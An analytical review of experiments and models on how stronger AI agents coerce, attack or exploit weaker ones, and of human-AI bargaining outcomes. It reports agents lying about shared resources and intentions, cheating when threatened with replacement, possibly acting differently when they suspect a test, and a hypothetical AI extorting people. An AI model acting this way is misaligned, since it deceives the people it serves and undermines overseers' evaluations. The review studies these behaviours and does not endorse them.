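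A later study, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), tested a very large gap in strength by having language models play the United States and Denmark in a dispute over Greenland. Its simplest theoretical model predicts that the United States will apply pressure and Denmark will accept. When the wording encouraged neither coercion nor respect for law, the rate of cooperation was 87 percent, higher than that model would predict, so inequality alone did not make coercion the norm. But the two countries are allies, language models know a lot about both, and pressure over territory is not the same as an armed attack.

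### Threat and numbers in a simulated town

The side that feels endangered can also attack. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) divided 25 agents with jobs and personalities into two groups in a virtual town and ran the simulation for three simulated days. In some runs, they repeatedly inserted a statement into each agent's perceptions and memories that the other group threatened its safety and resources (a "realistic" threat). In others, the threat was to the group's values and traditions (a "symbolic" threat). Some runs combined the two threats and some denied both, with ten runs of each kind.

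Agents committed more hostile acts under either kind of threat, but realistic threat had about twice the effect of symbolic threat in the statistical model. Adding a symbolic threat to a realistic one made almost no difference. Friendly contact between the groups predicted less hostility in the following hour. The researchers did not assign that contact, however, so other differences between the agents could be responsible.

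An agent that repeatedly reads that it feels threatened may in effect be following an instruction. Abdurahman and colleagues partly answer this objection by examining the model's internal activity. They identified a pattern that distinguished hostile responses from peaceful ones, and found that the threat statements moved the model's activity towards it. When they strengthened the pattern directly, without any threat statement, average hostility rose from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. This shows that the pattern influences behaviour, but not that an agent would start to feel threatened just because it had a stronger neighbour.

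A second set of 160 runs is more relevant to unequal strength. In half of them, one group had 20 members and the other had five. Hostility came mainly from the majority, especially when the two groups lived in separate parts of town. The researchers did not tell the agents which group was larger, so group size could affect their behavior only through what they experienced in the town.

This result fits the idea that the stronger side attacks more, and the experiment is one of the few to vary the relative size of groups of language-model agents. But the difference was clear only when Abdurahman and colleagues analysed the town as a whole. For individual agents it pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The analysis also used the total size of each group, not the number of members present at each hostile act, so we can't tell whether agents became hostile when they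 outnumbered the other group where they were, or whether members of a large group reinforced each other's hostility in conversation.

The paper's "hostile" category is also broad. It includes hateful and disruptive behaviour as well as violence, and one example is an agent who interrupts a discussion to denounce the other group. Much of this would not count as aggression in the sense used in the opening section.

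### What these tests measure

The choice of model can determine an experiment's result. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small because, in preliminary tests, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either showed no hostility or refused to produce it. Yet GPT-4o was the most aggressive model in the two-agent test. The same model may refuse to write hateful remarks in a simulated town and still eliminate a neighbour on a grid, so it would be misleading to label GPT-4o as either aggressive or peaceful in general.

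Assigned roles also influence behaviour. Payne named one side the aggressor in every game and described Beta's leader as unpredictable, so when Gemini played Beta and called its unpredictability a tool, it was at least partly staying in character. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles, which shows that the role doesn't determine everything, but not how any of them would act without one. In the simulated society of Zhou and colleagues, agents whose role was to be selfish attacked even their own kind without being told to.

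The effects of a prompt's wording are hard to predict. One sentence about a game may have stopped most of GPT-4o's attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be replaced if they lost, which had little effect on cheating. Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater pressure. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. The language of the prompt may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's simulations were all in English, and asks whether cultural associations in other languages could make models more restrained.

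Because wording has unpredictable effects, a study of unequal strength should describe the inequality in more than one way. "Your neighbour is weak" might suggest an easy target, or someone who needs help. A number in a table of energy levels would have fewer of these associations. Borah avoids the problem by changing the rules on who may take how much from a shared pool, but the agents in that experiment can't attack each other.

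Another objection is that these agents have nothing to lose. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that conflict and cooperation exist only among parties with something at stake, and describes language-model agents as "sophisticated but *disinterested*". A model that loses all its energy on a grid is no worse off. If so, the *c* in these experiments only describes a character in a story, and we shouldn't expect a model to respond to it as a chimpanzee responds to the risk of injury. This weakens any comparison with animals. The objection is less reassuring about deployed agents, since a program that shuts down a rival because its instructions seem to call for it does the same damage whether or not it cares about the outcome.

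Models may also recognise that they are in a test, since neither a grid with two starving agents nor a war between Alpha and Beta looks much like ordinary work. A model that suspects a test might hold back to appear safe, or attack more freely because nobody can get hurt. The results with the game sentence don't show which is more likely. Attacks fell for two of the three models that had attacked, but besides indicating that the situation was artificial, the sentence may have changed what kind of character the models thought they were playing.

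If a model suspects a test and holds back by a similar amount against weak and strong opponents, the difference between its two attack rates could still be informative, even though both rates are too low. But there is no difference to measure if a model never attacks in tests, which was the case for GPT-4.1 and the Claude models on the grid.

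## How stronger agents can exploit weaker ones without attacking

A model that never attacks in tests may still treat weaker agents badly. A strong agent can take most of a resource because the weaker one yields, use up a resource that both depend on, or mislead the weaker one about what it plans to do.

To tell whether a peaceful agent is exploiting a weaker one, we need a baseline for the weaker agent's position. We could use what it would get among equals or what it would have if the two had never met, and these baselines can lead to different conclusions about whether it is being exploited.

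### Moving last

SovSim, the simulation that Borah built to study bosses and kings, lasts up to 12 rounds. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120, and each may take up to $30 a round, in steps of $3. Whatever they leave then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses for good. An agent's payoff for the round is

(amount it takes)/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4.

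Taking another $3 therefore earns an agent $1 but costs every agent, itself included, $0.75. The taker gains a net $0.25, and the other three lose $2.25 between them. The four agents can take $60 a round from a full pool, or $15 each, and it will still refill.

Borah ran 11 language models five times each in four versions of the game. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and none is among today's strongest.

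| Version | What the last mover can do | Runs that lasted 12 rounds (of 55) | Average fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equals | Nobody moves last | 52 | – |
| Boss | See what the others took | 36 | 34.5% |
| King | Also take everything left | 15 | 72.7% |
| King who may misreport | Also lie about the size of the pool | 7 | 87.3% |

The survival rate is the share of runs that reached the twelfth round. The last column compares each model's rate with its own rate among equals, then averages over the models.

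In these runs, giving one of the four agents more power was often enough to ruin the arrangement for all of them. But all four were copies of one model, so the results can't show whether a more capable model would exploit a less capable one.

Even a completely selfish king should wait until the last round to take everything if the three "peasants", as the instructions call them, keep taking only $12 each. That leaves $84 for the king to draw from. If the king takes it all, it earns $28 and the game ends. If it takes $24, it earns $8 + $15 = $23, and the remaining $60 doubles to the original $120. The king can therefore earn $23 in each of the first 11 rounds and $28 in the last, for a total of $281.

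Seven of the 11 models never kept the pool going for 12 rounds with an ordinary king. In all seven, the four agents together earned less than a single agent had earned on average among equals, so the exploiter lost too. When Borah separately asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that would pay more over several rounds, they chose correctly at least 92 percent of the time, which suggests that misunderstanding the game doesn't fully explain the exploitation.

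The peasants sometimes took too much as well. With o4-mini, they took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount every time, compared with about 20 percent of the time when all four agents were equal. Some of GPT-5's peasants reasoned that holding back was pointless if the king could take whatever they left. This resembles the preventive attacks discussed earlier, except that the weaker side grabs resources instead of attacking.

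The boss version produced a clearer example of profitable exploitation. When the boss and workers all ran on GPT-5, the boss took about $30 a round and the workers about $9 each, for a total of $57, so the pool survived in all five runs. On these figures, the boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75, whereas each would have earned $20 if all four had taken $15. The group did very well in that the pool survived and total earnings were slightly higher than with equal shares, but the boss gained at the workers' expense.

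### The kings that held back

With an ordinary king, the pool survived all five runs for GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash, three for DeepSeek-V3.2 and two for o3. Gemini's king was unusually restrained. The Gemini peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, and the king compensated by taking less than an equal share in 11 of 12 rounds.

This restraint disappeared when Gemini's king could also misreport the size of the pool, and the pool collapsed after three rounds in every run. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 100 to 60 percent, while DeepSeek's stayed at 60 percent. In the six models whose announcements Borah analysed, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. They usually understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less and leave more for the king. Misreporting made payoffs less equal but did not clearly shorten the pool's life further.

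The instructions probably encouraged some of this lying, because they told the king that its announcement did not need to match the true value and asked it to explain its "strategy". The words "king" and "peasant" seem to have mattered less, since the results hardly changed when Borah replaced them with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

### What human kings did

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) reports the original experiment, in which groups of four people played a single round. It paired the common pool game with a second game that had the same possible payoffs. In the second game, each person started with private money and could contribute some of it to a shared fund, where it tripled in value. A king could take what the others had contributed. A king who cared only about money should behave the same way in both games.

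According to Borah's account of the results, which covers 280 human participants, kings took an average of $18.16 from the common pool but only $0.63 from the others' contributions, even though they had the same power in both games. Borah did not run the contribution game with language models, so we don't know whether they would also take less from contributions.

Borah considers GPT-4o the model closest to the human kings, because its king took an average of $17.40 in the first round, compared with $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini's. But the human kings had no later rounds to consider, so a selfish one would have done best by taking everything. There was always at least $30 to take, since three peasants could remove no more than $90. Human kings who took about $18 were therefore giving up money, whereas GPT-4o's king had 11 more rounds to earn from. The last round is a fairer comparison, and in it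 GPT-4o's king took about $75. Its stated reason was that it no longer needed to consider sustainability. Its earlier restraint looks more like a way to earn more in later rounds than concern for the peasants.

### When one model believes another

Agents can exploit others without having special rights. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had five agents play ten rounds of the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the person who eats it, while a cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more in value and pays only $1.20 more, because the other four cover the rest of the $6 difference. Before ordering, each agent wrote a private plan and then publicly announced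 what it would order, but it was free to order something else.

A single Llama 4 Maverick agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned $2.37. We would expect these averages if the GPT agents always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, the Llama agent averaged only $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62.

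Shi and colleagues think the models understood announcements differently. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, as if the announcements were commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. Speaking last, after hearing all the others, didn't protect the Llama agent, probably because it believed false announcements. Among GPT agents, its earnings fell to $0.23.

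Shi and colleagues did not measure capability, so this result should not be read as a strong model beating a weak one. Five Llama agents playing together also earned more than five GPT agents did, at $2.99 each compared with $2.00. Llama's willingness to order cheaply helped it when it played with copies of itself but hurt it when it played with other models. The result also changed with the number of agents. Two Llama agents among three GPT agents averaged $4.38, which was $2.85 *more* than the GPT agents earned.

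Shi and colleagues warn that the effect also depends on the game. It was strongest in the Diner's Dilemma, where one agent's restraint directly saves the others money. The gaps were much smaller in a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, because exploiting a partner brings little benefit there.

The agents' ratings of each other are a poor guide to how well they are doing. When GPT and Claude agents played together, their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale after they started announcing their expensive orders honestly. But they kept ordering the expensive dish, earning $2.00 when they could have earned $3.00.

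An agent can also profit from knowing something its partner doesn't. In one game in Pham (2025), *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, an adviser earned a commission for sending a customer to the wrong restaurant, and models that chose to do this without instructions to deceive usually succeeded. Agents can also agree openly to lopsided terms, as they did in the CoopEval contract experiments. None of these results isolates the effect of capability. Researchers could test it by having agents of measured ability negotiate over the same prize with the same information, and swapping their roles.

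### A bargain that leaves one side worse off

Mohseni models when humans would end up better off than before advanced AI existed. The model separates what each side gets if bargaining fails, called its disagreement point, from what each side would have without the other. A side will refuse any deal worse than its disagreement point, but it may still end up worse off than if the two had never met.

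Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is

1 − *e*^(−*sx*),

where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*. To match their earlier payoff, humans now need *sx* = 1, which means a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources four times as productive, a quarter of them is enough.

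The AI in the basic model cares only about its own output. With human help, it produces κ(1 − *x*), where κ is its capability. Without human help, it can use all the resources but is less productive, and gets θκ. Here θ is its independence from humans, from 0 (it can do nothing alone) to 1 (it doesn't need them). The AI gains from working with humans only if

κ(1 − *x*) > θκ, or *x* < 1 − θ.

Both sides are therefore better off with each other than without if 1/*s* < *x* < 1 − θ and *x* is enough to keep human workers and institutions functioning. With *s* = 4, such a share exists only if θ is below 0.75.

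| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share the AI would give up | Human payoff at that share | Better than 0.63? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | No, the same |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.33 | No |

Capability, κ, cancels out of the condition. An AI a thousand times more capable would still share generously if it would lose most of its output without human help. Capability matters in this part of the model only if it makes the AI more independent, and Mohseni assumes it does.

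Humans may not get a good deal even when one exists. Suppose θ is 0.6, so that any share between 0.25 and 0.40 would benefit both sides. Suppose humans need a tenth of the resources to keep working, and that a breakdown in relations would halve their earlier payoff, leaving 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power offers them only that tenth, which is worth 0.33. They accept because 0.33 is slightly more than 0.32. The AI produces 0.9κ instead of 0.6κ. No other division would make one side better off without hurting the other. Nobody has fought, but humans have about half of what they had before AI.

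Humans can be protected by their ability to do damage even when the AI doesn't need them. A fully independent AI will still give humans a quarter of the resources as long as they could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. Suppose they could destroy 30 percent. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive and humans can do no more damage than before, they can destroy only 3 percent of its potential output, which is too little to protect them.

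### Trade, extortion and being left alone

Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib are more hopeful about trade. They argue that if AI systems could own property and make contracts, both sides could gain from dealing with each other repeatedly. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) illustrates the idea with an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were about as capable as a human, stealing would put it at risk of being deactivated and making no more paperclips. If it could own property, it would do better by buying or making them openly, so legal rights would make peace more valuable to it.

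A commenter on Barnett's essay objects that a negotiated deal may be extortion. An AI that could profit from releasing a pandemic might demand money not to release it. People would rather pay than face the pandemic, so both sides prefer the deal, and the AI can come back later with a larger demand. This seems to be a valid criticism of relying on bargaining alone. Barnett answers that laws can make such behaviour unprofitable for most agents, which is plausible as long as someone is strong enough to enforce them.

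Mohseni objects that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing what humans supply. Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit and set aside the most capable systems, which, as Mohseni quotes them, "may simply not need anything from humans".

The model partly supports Barnett's other argument, that an AI with no need of humans has less reason to harm them because satisfying them takes few resources. If *s* rises from 4 to 100, humans need only 1 percent of the resources to be as well off as before. But an AI that neither needs humans, fears them nor cares about them has no reason to hand over even 1 percent. The outcome then depends on whether the AI wants what humans already have. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can reach its goals without taking anything from humans, they keep their earlier position. If its goals have no upper limit, it could leave them worse off just by outbidding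 them for land and energy.

Horses are an uncomfortable precedent because their numbers fell even though their owners weren't hostile to them. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

### Two AI systems

For any two agents that bargain, the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree, can differ from what each would have had if they had never met. Suppose a weak software agent completes 40 jobs a day on a machine that only it uses. A much faster agent then starts using the machine and can claim so much of the free computing time that the weak agent would finish only ten. The fast agent offers to leave it enough time for 15 jobs if it helps with some of the fast agent's work. The weak agent should accept. A log would show a voluntary agreement and no attack, although the weak agent now completes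 25 fewer jobs a day than before the fast agent arrived.

Mohseni's assumption that the stronger side becomes independent is less likely to hold between AI systems. A strong agent may still need a weaker one that holds the only login to a database or does routine work more cheaply. But Mohseni shows that if the stronger side can buy the same help from several identical suppliers, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal. Copies of a model are nearly identical suppliers, so a thousand copies of a cheap model might do most of a stronger agent's work and still have no bargaining power unless they or their owners negotiate together. If several strong agents competed for the same helper, its share of the gains would rise.

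The 1/*s* figure shouldn't be applied directly to artificial agents, because it depends on Mohseni's payoff function and on comparing humans with their own past. A newly created agent may have no earlier position to compare with, and if its goals have no upper limit, no share will be enough for it.

Generous agents may also lose out to less generous ones. In another part of Mohseni's model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If the generous variants give away a quarter of their resources, a variant that gives nothing will spread unless it expects to lose at least a quarter of its own in penalties. Monitors that take half of an offender's resources would have to catch it at least half the time to prevent this. Something similar could happen among commercial agents if companies copy whichever agent brings in the most money, though companies can also retire agents that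 cheat their partners.

Exploitation matters whether or not a weak agent can itself be wronged, because the person it represents can be harmed. If a shopper's agent believes every claim that a retailer's agent makes, the shopper overpays. Unlike a chimpanzee caught alone, though, the shopper can refuse to deal with that retailer again. Where refusing is easy, the weaker agent's disagreement point (what it gets if there is no deal) stays close to what it would have had anyway, so the stronger agent has little room to exploit it.
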